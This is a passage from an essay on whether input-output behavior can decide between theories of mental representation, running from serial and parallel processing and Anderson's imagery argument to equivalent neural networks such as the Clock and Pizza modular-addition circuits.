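In serial processing, work on one item starts only when work on the previous item has ended, whereas in parallel processing, work on the items overlaps, though it may end at different times. Sternberg's 1966 experiment on remembered digits persuaded many psychologists that people search memory serially, because response times rose in a straight line as the list grew. If a serial search takes 40 ms per digit, searching lists of one to four digits takes 40, 80, 120 and 160 ms.

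Townsend (1990) explains in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* that Sternberg had ruled out only parallel models with unlimited capacity, in which processing other items at the same time doesn't slow an item down. These models also predict longer times for longer lists, since the slowest of four items tends to take longer than a single item, but the increases get smaller. A parallel model with limited capacity can produce the straight line. Suppose the mind completes 25 items per second in total and divides its effort among the remaining items. The average time between completions is then 40 ms, as in the serial model.

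With two items, the match can extend well beyond average times. The usual example assumes exponential processing times, so the chance of finishing in the next instant doesn't depend on how long processing has already taken. Suppose a person processes A and B in parallel, at rates of 3 and 1 per second. The rates add to 4 per second, so the first item finishes after 0.25 seconds on average. That item is A with probability 3/4. If A finishes first, B needs another second on average. If B finishes first, A needs another third of a second on average.

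A serial model can reproduce all of this. It starts with A with probability 0.75 and otherwise with B, and it completes the first item at a rate of 4 per second in either case. It then processes the remaining item, at a rate of 1 per second if that is B and 3 per second if it is A. The table gives the probability density for each order, where t is the time of the first completion and s is the additional time until the second.

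| Order | Parallel model | Serial model |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 3e⁻³ᵗ × e⁻ᵗ × e⁻ˢ = 3e⁻⁴ᵗe⁻ˢ | 0.75 × 4e⁻⁴ᵗ × e⁻ˢ = 3e⁻⁴ᵗe⁻ˢ |
| B, then A | e⁻ᵗ × e⁻³ᵗ × 3e⁻³ˢ = 3e⁻⁴ᵗe⁻³ˢ | 0.25 × 4e⁻⁴ᵗ × 3e⁻³ˢ = 3e⁻⁴ᵗe⁻³ˢ |

Both models finish the two items in about 1.08 seconds on average and agree on every other feature of the times, so repeating the experiment more often could not tell them apart. Townsend and Vorberg proved equivalences like this for wide classes of models in the 1970s. Townsend added that the equivalence is only between the mathematical descriptions and doesn't mean that a parallel machine works like a serial one.

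The serial model needs some odd assumptions to produce the match. It processes B at rate 4 when B comes first and at rate 1 when B comes second, and A's rate also depends on its position. A psychologist who insists that an item takes equally long in either position can reject this model, but not every possible serial model.

### Slowing each item separately

Psychologists made progress by changing the speed of each item separately and comparing the models across conditions. An experimenter might show each item either bright or dim, which gives four combinations. If dimming an item slows only the work on that item, the useful measure is the interaction contrast, which compares the cost of dimming B when A is dim with its cost when A is bright:

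(time with both dim − time with only A dim) − (time with only B dim − time with both bright)

The next table assumes exponentially distributed processing times that average 200 ms for a bright item and 400 ms for a dim one, and leaves out the time needed to press a button.

| Model | Both dim | One dim | Both bright | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, finishes both items | 800 ms | 600 ms | 400 ms | 0 ms |
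| Parallel, finishes both items | 600 ms | 467 ms | 300 ms | −33 ms |
| Parallel, responds after the first | 200 ms | 133 ms | 100 ms | +33 ms |

In the serial model, dimming B adds 200 ms whether A is bright or dim. If the items are processed in parallel and both must finish, dimming B adds less time when A is dim, because the response often has to wait for A anyway. If the first item to finish triggers the response, dimming B adds more time when A is dim, because a bright A often finishes before B does. Townsend reports that the direction of these differences holds for independent parallel processes in general, so researchers don't need to know the processing rates or assume exponential processing times.

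In 1995, Townsend and Georgie Nozawa took this further in *Spatio-temporal properties of elementary perception*. The method applies the same contrast at each moment to S, the proportion of responses that people have not yet made. If the first item to finish triggers the response, people who have not responded have finished neither item, so S is the product of the proportions unfinished for A and for B. The contrast then becomes a product too:

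(A unfinished when dim − A unfinished when bright) × (B unfinished when dim − B unfinished when bright)

If dimming leaves more work unfinished at every moment, both factors are positive, and so is the contrast. If a parallel process must finish both items, similar algebra shows that the contrast is negative at every moment. The curve's shape can also distinguish serial models that the average can't. If a serial process stops after one item, the contrast is zero at every moment. If it finishes both, the contrast is typically negative at first and positive later, and the two parts cancel in the average.

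These tests would seem to rule out the serial copy of the parallel model with rates of 3 for A and 1 for B. Suppose dimming A halves its rate to 1.5. In the parallel model, nothing else changes. To match it, the serial copy must start with A with probability 0.6 instead of 0.75 and complete its first item at rate 2.5 instead of 4. Dimming A must therefore slow the serial copy's work on B whenever B comes first.

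The test excludes the serial copy by assuming selective influence, meaning that each manipulation changes only the process it is aimed at. This assumption is plausible when the items are far apart, but experimenters can't verify it directly because they can't observe the time spent on each item. They usually check it indirectly, by testing whether dimming an item delays responses across the whole distribution. The serial copy violates selective influence but still passes this check, because it produces the same response times as the parallel model in all four conditions.

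The tests also assume that people keep the same arrangement in every condition. A contrast of zero is weak evidence for serial processing if the experiment was too small to detect a contrast of 33 ms. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, still called serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart". They said researchers must consider together when processing stops, whether the items depend on each other, and how much capacity there is. Later work deals with some of the restrictions, including *Extending systems factorial technology to errored responses* (Little, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which extends the method to trials on which people answer wrongly.

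Accuracy can be used as a test that doesn't rely on dimming. Suppose people see five items together for 200 ms, or one at a time for 200 ms each. When the items appear together, a serial process has only about 40 ms for each, so accuracy should fall. A parallel process with enough capacity has the full 200 ms for each item in both cases. Townsend cites two experiments of this kind whose results supported parallel processing. Other methods suggested that people process simple patterns in parallel but may have to process complex ones one at a time. Whether processing is serial or parallel therefore seems to depend on the task, and researchers can use behavior to determine which it is if selective influence holds.

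### What a test of format would need

A comparable test of format would need a prediction that distinguishes every array model from every propositional model, whatever the speed of their operations. It would also need manipulations that psychologists have independent reason to think affect only one component of the mind.

Anderson's copies are harder to rule out by testing for selective influence than the serial copy is. The serial copy fails because slowing one item forces changes elsewhere in the model. In Anderson's construction, each step of the original has its own counterpart in the copy. If a manipulation slows one operation on the grid by 50 ms, the theorist can assume that it also slows the matching operation on propositions by 50 ms and leave everything else unchanged. The copy therefore satisfies selective influence whenever the original does.

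Manipulating the parts of a representation is more promising, because the parts of one format need not correspond to the parts of the other. An upright L can be stored as a 3×3 grid, 100 / 100 / 110, or as a shape and an angle, (L, 0°). Suppose an experimenter could make people lose one cell from the bottom row of a remembered figure. Someone who stores the grid might remember 100 / 100 / 100, a vertical line. Someone who stores the shape and angle could lose either one, but no single change would turn that description into a line. That person should instead mistake the figure for a tilted L or a mirror image, or forget what it was. The kind of error would then distinguish the two formats, provided the manipulation damaged the memory and not the original view of the figure.

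The same errors would not distinguish the grid from a list of nine statements about its cells, because losing one statement has the same effect as losing one cell. Damage that regularly spread to neighboring cells would fit a spatial medium well, but a theorist could account for it with the list by adding a rule that links statements about neighboring cells. The test would therefore show how memory divides up a figure, which is part of what a theory of format claims, but not whether the parts are cells or propositions.

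Research on serial and parallel processing has moved toward testing hypotheses about representation and processing together. Wenger, Townsend and Ak (2025) presented a method for doing this in *The Sequential categorization-Identification paradigm*. In this tradition, a question about representation is often whether people register two dimensions of an object, such as its width and height, independently. The answer constrains a theory of what the mind stores, but either format, an array or a set of statements, could satisfy that constraint. The factorial tests that separate serial from parallel models don't provide a general way to distinguish these two formats either.

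## Whether models that match step for step are rival theories

An array model and a propositional model that match in every step and every response time may be the same theory. Anderson noted in his report that some people feel the distinction between two such models becomes "almost meaningless", and he said he would like to endorse that attitude.

Yet Anderson also concluded that, without decisive physiological evidence, nobody will be able to establish whether a mental representation is pictorial or propositional. The two claims seem to conflict. Someone who knows that the temperature is 20 degrees Celsius doesn't also need to find out whether it is "really" 68 degrees Fahrenheit. If the choice between pictures and propositions is like that, psychologists have no further fact about format to discover.

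Anderson explained his attitude by saying that systems with very different representations need not differ in behavior "at a useful level of abstraction". He also wrote that a model could be wrong about the brain's physical implementation and still be true in many other ways. He may have meant that the brain does have a particular format, but that a theory of behavior loses almost nothing by ignoring it.

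But this reading is hard to reconcile with Anderson's argument from efficiency. He found it compelling that evolution would have favored separate codes for spatial, verbal and abstract information. Evolution could favor separate codes only if they were different mechanisms, rather than different notations for the same one. In making that argument, he treated format as a fact about the mind with practical consequences, so he could not also have regarded it as almost meaningless.

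### Moore's machines

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore worked out what can be learned about a hidden mechanism from its behavior. He imagined an experimenter who can feed inputs to a machine and watch its outputs but can't open it. The machine has a finite number of states, each with its own output, and the current state and the input determine the next state.

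The table describes two such machines. Each has a lamp, and at every tick of a clock the experimenter either presses a button or waits.

| Machine | State | Lamp | Next state after a press | Next state after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three states | P | Off | Q | P |
| Three states | Q | On | R | Q |
| Three states | R | Off | Q | P |
| Two states | X | Off | Y | X |
| Two states | Y | On | X | Y |

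Suppose the first machine starts in state P and the second in state X, and the experimenter presses twice, waits once and presses again. The first machine goes through P, Q, R, P and Q, and the second goes through X, Y, X, X and Y. Both lamps are off, then on, off, off and on.

A longer experiment would not distinguish the two machines. The lamp is off in both P and R. A press takes either state to Q, and waiting takes either to P, so after one input the machine is in the same state whether it started in P or R. P and R are therefore behaviorally equivalent, meaning that any sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. Merging them into one state turns the first machine into the second.

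The same reasoning gives a general procedure for reducing a machine to a smaller one. We first group the machine's states by their outputs. If an input takes two states in the same group to different groups, we separate them, and we repeat this until no group splits. Each remaining group becomes one state of the smaller machine. For machines that can get from any state to any other, Moore proved that this smallest machine is unique except for the names of its states. Experiments can therefore identify states only up to behavioral equivalence.

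An experimenter can work out how a machine will always behave only by assuming a limit on its number of states. If someone presses a button 100 times and sees a lamp change every time, the machine might still be counting the presses and stop working after the 101st. Moore proved that, without such a limit, any finite experiment leaves possibilities like this open.

In the earlier example with the L-shaped figures, each of the eight starting states leads to a different combination of answer and response time, so no two are equivalent. The array model and the description model both have these eight states during the task, in the same order. The two models are identical as machines in Moore's sense, because the array 100 / 100 / 110 and the description (L, 0°) are two names for the same state.

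However, Moore's states have no internal parts. The behavior in this task requires at least eight states and shows how one leads to another, but it doesn't show whether each state consists of nine cells or of a shape and an angle, which was the question in the imagery dispute.

### The case for one theory

Anderson's own formula gives some reason to think that nothing is left to dispute. Suppose a theory says that a heater raises the temperature of a room by 10 degrees Celsius, so T(x) = x + 10. The conversion to Fahrenheit is f(x) = 1.8x + 32. The recipe for a copy then gives:

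T*(y) = f(T(f⁻¹(y))) = 1.8((y − 32)/1.8 + 10) + 32 = y + 18

A model in which a heater raises the temperature by 10 degrees Celsius can be rewritten in Fahrenheit, so that the heater raises it by 18 degrees. The copy has different states and a different process, but nobody would call it a rival theory of heating. Someone who thinks that models matching step for step are one theory can say that Anderson's propositional copies are translations in the same sense.

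The philosopher Elliott Sober's principle that theorists should attribute only as much structure to beliefs as their explanations need supports this view. *Mental Representations* (Sober 1976) uses "proposition" to mean whatever logically equivalent sentences have in common, without any structure of its own. Sober argued that beliefs must have more structure than that, because people can accept one sentence while rejecting another that is logically equivalent to it. But he thought theorists would attribute too much structure if, for example, they treated every difference between sentences as a difference in belief, since someone could then believe that 7 + 5 = 12 without believing that 5 + 7 = 12.

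If an array and a description explain exactly the same behavior, Sober's principle suggests leaving out whatever distinguishes them. That leaves a pattern of states and transitions, much like Moore's smallest machine.

Sober did not draw this conclusion about formats. He thought that the structure of beliefs was an empirical question and that the answer might differ between species. He also expected experiments on response times to help answer it, though he recognized that they test a form of belief together with the operations on it. Under his principle, theorists leave out whatever they have no evidence for, but this doesn't show that it doesn't exist. For example, the smaller machine is the simpler theory of the lamp, but it is wrong about a box that contains a wheel with three positions.

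### The case for a fact about the mechanism

The temperature example can also be answered. The choice of scale for air temperature is only a choice of notation because air contains no numbers, but a thermostat does contain one. Suppose two thermostats turn on the heating at the same temperature, but one stores it as 20 degrees Celsius and the other as 68 degrees Fahrenheit. In binary, the first has 00010100 in its memory and the second has 01000100. They control a room identically, but an engineer can tell them apart by probing their memory.

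The engineer might not even need to look inside to tell the thermostats apart. Suppose a fault flips the binary digit worth 16 in both memories. The first thermostat's setting falls from 20 to 4 degrees Celsius, and the room gets cold. The second's rises from 68 to 84 degrees Fahrenheit, or about 29 degrees Celsius, and the room gets hot. The settings matched while both thermostats worked, but the same fault has opposite effects because the memories store different digits.

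New inputs can also reveal a difference. If the lamp machine had a second button that turned on the lamp in state R but not in state P, the two states would no longer be equivalent. Equivalence is relative to a set of inputs and outputs, and as Pylyshyn argued, nobody can list that set in advance.

Those who think format is a real fact must still explain what makes it real. In a thermostat, the pattern 01000100 stands for 68 degrees Fahrenheit only because the sensor and switch use it that way. In another device, the same pattern could be a letter or part of a picture. To identify the format of a pattern found in the brain, researchers would therefore also need to know how the brain uses it. This makes format harder to discover, but does not reduce it to a matter of notation.

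This argument is the stronger of the two when a theory describes what is inside the head, as the theories of the 1970s did. The one-theory view is right about theories that claim only that people pass through certain states in a certain order.

### Exemplars and summaries

A similar dispute concerned how people store categories such as "bird". Murphy (2016), in *Is there an exemplar theory of concepts?*, describes two main kinds of theory. Prototype theories say people rely on some form of summary description of the category, and exemplar theories say they remember individual members.

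An older version of this dispute began with George Berkeley's objection to John Locke that no picture could stand for triangles in general, since any picture has to show a particular kind of triangle. As Sober describes it, Berkeley's solution was that people use a particular picture but ignore its special features. David Hume also defended a theory of this kind. Collier (2005) writes in *Hume and cognitive science* that Hume's account was plausible, but that he failed to refute the rival view that people form abstract ideas, and the controversy ended in a stalemate.

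In his 1990 chapter *On the Indistinguishability of Exemplar Memory and Abstraction in Category Representation*, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued that the modern theories could not be told apart either. As with Anderson's formats, the difficulty is that a theorist may choose both what people store and how they use it. An abstraction can hold much more than an average, and with enough information and a suitable process it can match an exemplar theory.

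In a made-up example, someone has seen four birds from each of two species that differ only in how size and color go together.

| Kind of bird | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| Small and brown | 2 | 0 |
| Small and white | 0 | 2 |
| Large and brown | 0 | 2 |
| Large and white | 2 | 0 |

The person now sees another small brown bird. In an exemplar model, they compare it with each bird they remember. Let the similarity be 1 if both features match, 0.2 if one differs and 0.04 if both differ. The similarities add up to 1 + 1 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 2.08 for species A and 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 for species B. If the chance of choosing a species is its share of the combined total, the person chooses A about 72 percent of the time.

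In an abstraction model, the person has forgotten the individual birds and kept only the counts in the table. Multiplying each count by the similarity gives (2 × 1) + (2 × 0.04) = 2.08 for A and (2 × 0.2) + (2 × 0.2) = 0.8 for B. The predictions are the same, as they would be for any new bird described by these two features.

With a simpler summary, the person could only guess. If they had stored only how many birds of each species were small and how many were brown, both counts would be two for both species. Experiments can therefore reject some summaries but not all, because "abstraction" covers anything from an average to a table that leaves out almost nothing.

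Psychologists have nevertheless tested the two theories, with mixed results. *Exemplar Theory's Predicted Typicality Gradient Can Be Tested and Disconfirmed* concerns a task in which people learn categories of dot patterns distorted from a single pattern. Exemplar theory predicts how people's readiness to accept a pattern as a member varies with how typical it is. The observed relation had a different shape, which prototype theories fitted but even a more flexible exemplar model than usual did not.

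*Exemplars and prototypes in natural language concepts* (2008) reports the opposite result for 12 broad everyday categories. The exemplar model predicted people's ratings of typical members better than the prototype model, for both averages and individuals. This comparison is informative because both models came from one mathematical framework, which limited how far their processes could differ. Because most earlier tests had used artificial categories with simple stimuli, Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar compared the models on types of rock in *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain*.

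These studies answer Barsalou only in part. They show that psychologists can distinguish an exemplar model from a prototype model once both are specific enough, but he had asked about all exemplar theories and all abstraction theories. Hahn and Chater (1998) reached a similar conclusion about whether people use rules or similarity, suggesting that both classes might be too broad to test as a whole and that researchers might at best be able to test particular models. In *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends*, Barsalou (2016) reviewed 15 articles on concepts and still found much disagreement about the role of abstraction.

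In the bird example, the theories may again differ only in notation, because an exemplar theorist could describe the table as a list of remembered birds with identical ones grouped together. If the mind keeps one record for each kind of bird and updates its count whenever another appears, theorists have little left to dispute except whether to call the record an abstraction.

### Building one adequate model

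Anderson's colleagues often reacted to his argument with disbelief or dismay, because it seemed to make cognitive psychology impossible. He thought psychologists only needed to change their aim slightly, from finding the one true theory to building a model that predicts intelligent behavior in a wide variety of situations, without claiming that no other model could do the same.

Some researchers used results like Anderson's to defend collecting data with little theory. He rejected this because experiments can still refute a model even if other models make the same predictions.

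Anderson even found equivalent models reassuring, writing that if a model is equivalent to many others, "we can be more confident in its basic truth". This is correct only for what the models share. Suppose someone gives a picture model a 30 percent chance of being right and an equivalent propositional model a 20 percent chance, and the two can't both be right. The pattern of states they share then has at least a 50 percent chance of being right, but the picture model's chance is still 30 percent.

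Anderson compared models that match step for step to the wave and particle models of light. Physicists find each useful for different calculations, and they made progress without deciding between them. Psychologists could likewise use a list of angles to work out how long a rotation takes, and a grid to work out where two imagined drawings overlap.

The analogy supports his practical advice better than his claim of equivalence. The older wave and particle models of light made different predictions, and neither could explain every experiment. Physicists eventually replaced both with quantum theory. The two versions of quantum mechanics that Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger developed in 1925 and 1926 are a closer parallel, because they look very different but make the same predictions. Most physicists regard them as one theory. They regard Newton's and Hamilton's laws of planetary motion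 the same way, and Pylyshyn contrasted those laws with theories of mental format.

### From the mechanism to the environment

In *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), Anderson looked for explanations that depended less on the hidden mechanism, using a method he called rational analysis. A theorist states what goal people have, describes the environment in which they pursue it, and makes as few assumptions as possible about the limits on their thinking. The theorist then works out which behavior would serve the goal best and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the theorist revises the assumptions and tries again.

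In 1978 Anderson used the assumption that the mind works efficiently as one way to choose among theories of format. He later made a version of this assumption the basis of the explanation.

In Anderson's account of memory, for example, forgetting can be a sensible response to how often people need old information, whatever format they store it in. Looking up a memory has a cost C, and finding a useful one brings a gain G. If p is the probability that a person will need a particular memory, looking it up is worthwhile only when pG is greater than C. Suppose the cost is a tenth of the gain, and the probability of needing a certain fact is 20 percent a day after learning it, 12 percent after a week and 5 percent after a month. The person should then look for the fact after a day or a week, but not after a month.

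This approach has an advantage because researchers can observe the environment. They can count how often a word or name comes up again after a given time, but not the cells in a mental array. Anderson also analyzed categories this way, treating them as a means of predicting features that a person hasn't yet seen. His model puts similar objects into groups. If every object gets its own group, the model works much like an exemplar theory, and if the groups are large, it works more like a theory based on summaries. Which of these happens depends partly on the objects.

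But behavior doesn't fully determine a rational analysis either. The rule for memory depends only on the ratio of C to G, so doubling both leaves every prediction unchanged. More generally, a theorist who can revise the goal, the costs and the description of the environment may find several combinations that fit the same behavior. Measuring the environment independently reduces this freedom, but it can't reveal what people are trying to achieve.

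Rational analysis also leaves the question of format unanswered, since two minds with different formats could both behave optimally. Anderson kept building models of the mechanism, including ACT-R, and used ideas from his rational analysis to decide how ACT-R's memory should behave.

### Matching the parts

Whether two matching models are rivals depends on how detailed the match is. Anderson's proof matches only whole states. A stricter standard would also require the parts of each state to match, so that changing a part in one model has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the other. Two models that met this standard for every possible change, including damage, could reasonably be called one theory in two notations.

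A 3×3 grid and a list of nine statements about its cells are nearly equivalent, since losing a statement has the same effect as losing a cell. The main remaining difference is whether the medium itself or a rule makes cells neighbors, which is Palmer's question about intrinsic representation.

The grid and the description (L, 90°) fail the stricter requirement because the grid has nine parts that can change separately and the description has only two. The models in Anderson's main example, the rotated letter R, also fail it. A small rotation changes five numbers in the list of statements, while in the grid it can change every cell along the edges of the letter. No single cell corresponds to the number that gives the direction of the crossbar.

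Evidence about the parts of a stored figure could therefore decide between these models. Researchers would have to study brain damage, stimulate the brain or record from it to find out which parts can change while the rest stay the same, and then find out how later processes use each part. If turning a letter changed a few quantities and left everything else alone, that would count strongly against the grid. By this standard, Anderson was wrong to call the distinction almost meaningless in his own example, even if researchers cannot tell the two models apart with ordinary response-time experiments.

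## What input-output behavior reveals about representations in neural networks

Researchers can test Anderson's argument directly on artificial neural networks, because they can infer what is inside a network from its outputs and then examine the network to check the inference. Networks with very different internal organization can produce the same outputs, but mathematicians have proved that for some classes of network, the outputs determine almost everything inside.

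A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each made of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by an adjustable weight, adds up the products and a constant called its bias, and usually applies a simple function to the total. The result is the unit's activation. Researchers usually call a layer's activations the network's representation of its current input. But according to *Representation biases* (2025), many count a pattern of activity as a representation only if they can reliably decode information from it and if altering it changes the system's behavior in the expected way.

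A network's behavior is the output it produces for each input. Response times add little, since a network with a fixed series of layers performs the same calculations for every input. But the output often gives more information than a person's button press, because many networks give a probability for every possible answer.

### Changing the activations but not the output

A made-up network calculates what a group pays for admission when adults pay $3 and children pay $1. It has a hidden layer between its input and output, with two units that hold the number of adults and the number of children. A second network calculates the same price, but its two hidden units hold the total number of people and the number of children. The table shows both networks for a group of five adults and two children.

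| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 5 adults, 2 children | 7 people, 2 children |
| Output weights | 3 and 1 | 3 and −2 |
| Price | 3 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 17 | 3 × 7 − 2 × 2 = 17 |

The prices agree for every group. In general, suppose a network multiplies its input x by a table of weights W₁ to get the activations h, and multiplies h by W₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix A, someone can replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹:

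(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The activations change from h to Ah, but A⁻¹ cancels A, so the output stays the same. This is Anderson's compensation, where A is his mapping f and W₂A⁻¹ is his new decoding D ∘ f⁻¹. In the example, A turns the pair (adults, children) into (adults + children, children).

The second network also avoids the objection that translation takes time. W₂A⁻¹ is a single table of weights, the same size as W₂. Whoever chose the weights did the conversion from people back into adults once, in advance, so the network runs without an extra conversion step.

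*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyzes purely linear networks of this kind that compute the same function with the smallest possible error. Their representations can differ in how well they support simple decoding, how sensitive they are to noise, and what results they give in representational similarity analysis, a method that compares systems by how similar their responses to different inputs are. The admission networks show why such comparisons can mislead. In the first network, the activations for one adult and one child are as far apart as those for an empty group and an adult with a child (about 1.41 in both cases). In the second network, these distances are 1 and about 2.24, respectively. Comparing the two networks by these distances would reveal a difference that has no effect on any price.

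Noise can make such a difference detectable in the network's output. If each activation has independent noise with a variance of 1, the price has a variance of 3² + 1² = 10 in the first network and 3² + 2² = 13 in the second. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) extends the investigation to nonlinear networks, in which a wider range of representations can compute the same function.

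### Reordering and rescaling rectified units

Most practical networks are not linear, which rules out most choices of A. One common unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes on a positive total unchanged and turns a negative total into zero. Suppose both admission networks used ReLUs and the input was −5 and 2, which might describe a change in a group's size. The first network's activations would be 0 and 2, and its output would be 2. The second network's totals would be −3 and 2, its activations 0 and 2, and its output −4. The outputs differ because the second network mixes the two numbers before rectifying them, and the mixing no longer cancels out.

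Two changes still do. One is to reorder the units of a layer, along with their weights. The other is to multiply a unit's input weights and bias by a positive number and divide its output weights by the same number. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, include a short proof that rescaling never affects the output, because rectifying a number and then doubling it gives the same result as doubling it first. For instance, a unit with input weight 2 and output weight 3 computes the same function as one with weights 4 and 1.5:

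| Input | Weights 2 and 3 | Weights 4 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Activation 10, output 30 | Activation 20, output 30 |
| 1 | Activation 2, output 6 | Activation 4, output 6 |
| −5 | Activation 0, output 0 | Activation 0, output 0 |

These two networks need not be rival theories. Each unit in one has a counterpart in the other, and damaging a unit has the same effect as damaging its counterpart, so the networks meet the strict test of matching parts.

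Some rectified networks behave identically without being related in this way. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) gives an example of two networks with two hidden units each. In one network, the products of the units' input and output weights are 1 and 2, and in the other they are both 1.5. Both networks output 3x when the input x is positive and zero otherwise. Rescaling leaves each unit's product unchanged, so it cannot turn one network into the other. The difference doesn't show in the outputs because all the units switch on at the same point and an observer sees only their sum. As with Moore's machines, a smaller network, with one hidden unit, would produce the same behavior.

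### Two networks that draw the same skull

That example is artificial, but training can also produce networks that behave alike but differ internally. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the center, and outputs the pixel's color. Computing the color of every pixel produces an image that shows the network's entire behavior on that grid of pixels. A researcher can also plot each hidden unit's activation at every pixel, which gives one image per unit.

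Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Users chose the parents of each generation from 15 images, and an evolutionary algorithm varied the networks that generated them. One line of breeding produced an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in a standard layered form without changing its computation. They then gave the same layered architecture new random weights and trained it to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the usual method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After 100,000 steps on a 256×256 image, its skull looked the same as the original.

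In the evolved network's hidden units, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, no layer before the output was symmetric, and the units' images were a patchwork with many fine patterns unrelated to the skull. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network handles one regularity, such as the shape shared by the skull's two sides, in several disconnected places. "Entangled" means parts of the network that should be independent affect each other.

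They also varied one weight at a time and watched how the picture changed. In the evolved network, some weights changed the height of the mouth or made an eye wink. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the skull and broke its symmetry. They chose the printed examples to show both networks at their best, but also published the full set. Results were similar for a butterfly and an apple, and for trained networks with only rectified units.

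One possible explanation is that the trained network is just as orderly but spreads its order across many units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes how a rotation, which is one choice of A, can spread two independent computations over every unit of a layer while keeping them separable as directions in activation space. In vision models, for example, content and style occupy separable sets of directions even though the same units are involved in both. Judging a network one unit at a time can therefore make it look less organized than it is.

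Kumar and colleagues anticipated this. They redrew the trained network's layers along the directions in which activations varied most, and found only slightly more order. They also changed weights along random directions, which avoids having to choose which directions to treat as basic. The evolved network's skull still changed in more meaningful ways than the trained network's. This is good evidence that the difference is real for these pictures, though they compared only three images in detail, and people had bred the originals by choosing what they liked.

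The match in behavior also covers only 65,536 pixels, where the two networks' outputs are close enough to look identical. Either network could calculate colors between those pixels or outside the frame, where nothing in the training forced them to agree.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that large language models may have fractured representations too. They asked GPT-3, a 2020 model, to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it correctly answered 9 three times out of three. For 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. They consider this clear evidence that the model adds in different ways in different contexts. But a single process for adding could produce the same errors if the model encoded the numbers of animals badly, so the errors don't show whether the two cases differ in how the model encodes the numbers or in how it adds them.

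The later GPT-4 answered both questions correctly. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show whether the model had one way of adding or several that all worked. The extension to language models therefore remains a hypothesis. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the idea in terms of symmetry: two representations can be equivalent for everything observed and still respond differently when someone intervenes.

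### Two ways to add on a clock

An earlier case allows a more exact comparison because researchers worked out the formulas that the networks approximate. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour dial. Their dial had 59 numbers. Most of the networks learned to arrange the numbers around one or more circles, but they used the circles in two ways.

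Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described one method, the Clock. It treats each number as an angle and adds the two angles, which requires multiplying activations. Zhong and colleagues called the other method the Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers on a circle and finds which line through the center that midpoint lies on. On a 12-hour dial, 12 + 1 and 8 + 5 both equal 1. Their midpoints lie on opposite sides of the center but on the same line, which runs from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7.

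The Pizza method fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the dial. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 have different sums, 8 and 10, but both have their midpoint at the center. No later step can tell the pairs apart, as with the two diagonals that shared a description. A dial with 59 numbers has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs are still difficult. The Pizza network compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, compared with 91.4 percent for three circles.

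Both methods end with a score for every possible answer, and the network chooses the highest. For numbers a and b and a possible answer c, on a circle that has the numbers in their usual order, the scores are:

Clock: cos(2π(a + b − c)/59)

Pizza: |cos(π(a − b)/59)| × cos(2π(a + b − c)/59)

Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum, but the Pizza score has an extra factor that depends on the distance between a and b. The table applies the formulas to three problems.

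| Problem | Clock score for the correct answer | Pizza score for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 10 = 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 + 30 = 40 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| 10 + 39 = 49 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

As long as both methods give the right answers, an observer can't tell them apart from the chosen answers alone, but can from the scores. In the network that Zhong and colleagues identified as a Pizza, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula for about 75 percent. Whether behavior distinguishes the two methods therefore depends on whether the scores count as behavior.

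The scores still don't exclude every rival to the Pizza method. A theorist could fit them with the Clock method by adding a final step that multiplies each score by the extra factor, though this would be the kind of contrived theory Kosslyn disliked. Zhong and colleagues had further evidence from inside the networks. In the Pizza network, the same small change to either number's position on the circle had almost exactly the same effect on the scores, whereas in the Clock method the two effects generally differ.

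Later work questioned whether the two methods are really different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets someone identify a number from its remainders. For instance, 11 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Since 59 is prime, a network can use only approximate remainders. In one group of units in a Pizza network, a unit that responded strongly to a number also responded strongly to the numbers 4 above and below it. Several such groups together identified the answer.

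This doesn't refute the earlier finding, since the scores and the intermediate steps still differ. The two descriptions are at different levels of detail, and a researcher has to choose a level before counting the algorithms the networks learned.

### Recovering a network from its kinks

Rolnick and Körding instead asked when a network's outputs reveal what is inside it. Their method relies on the kink that a rectified unit leaves in the output at the point where it switches on.

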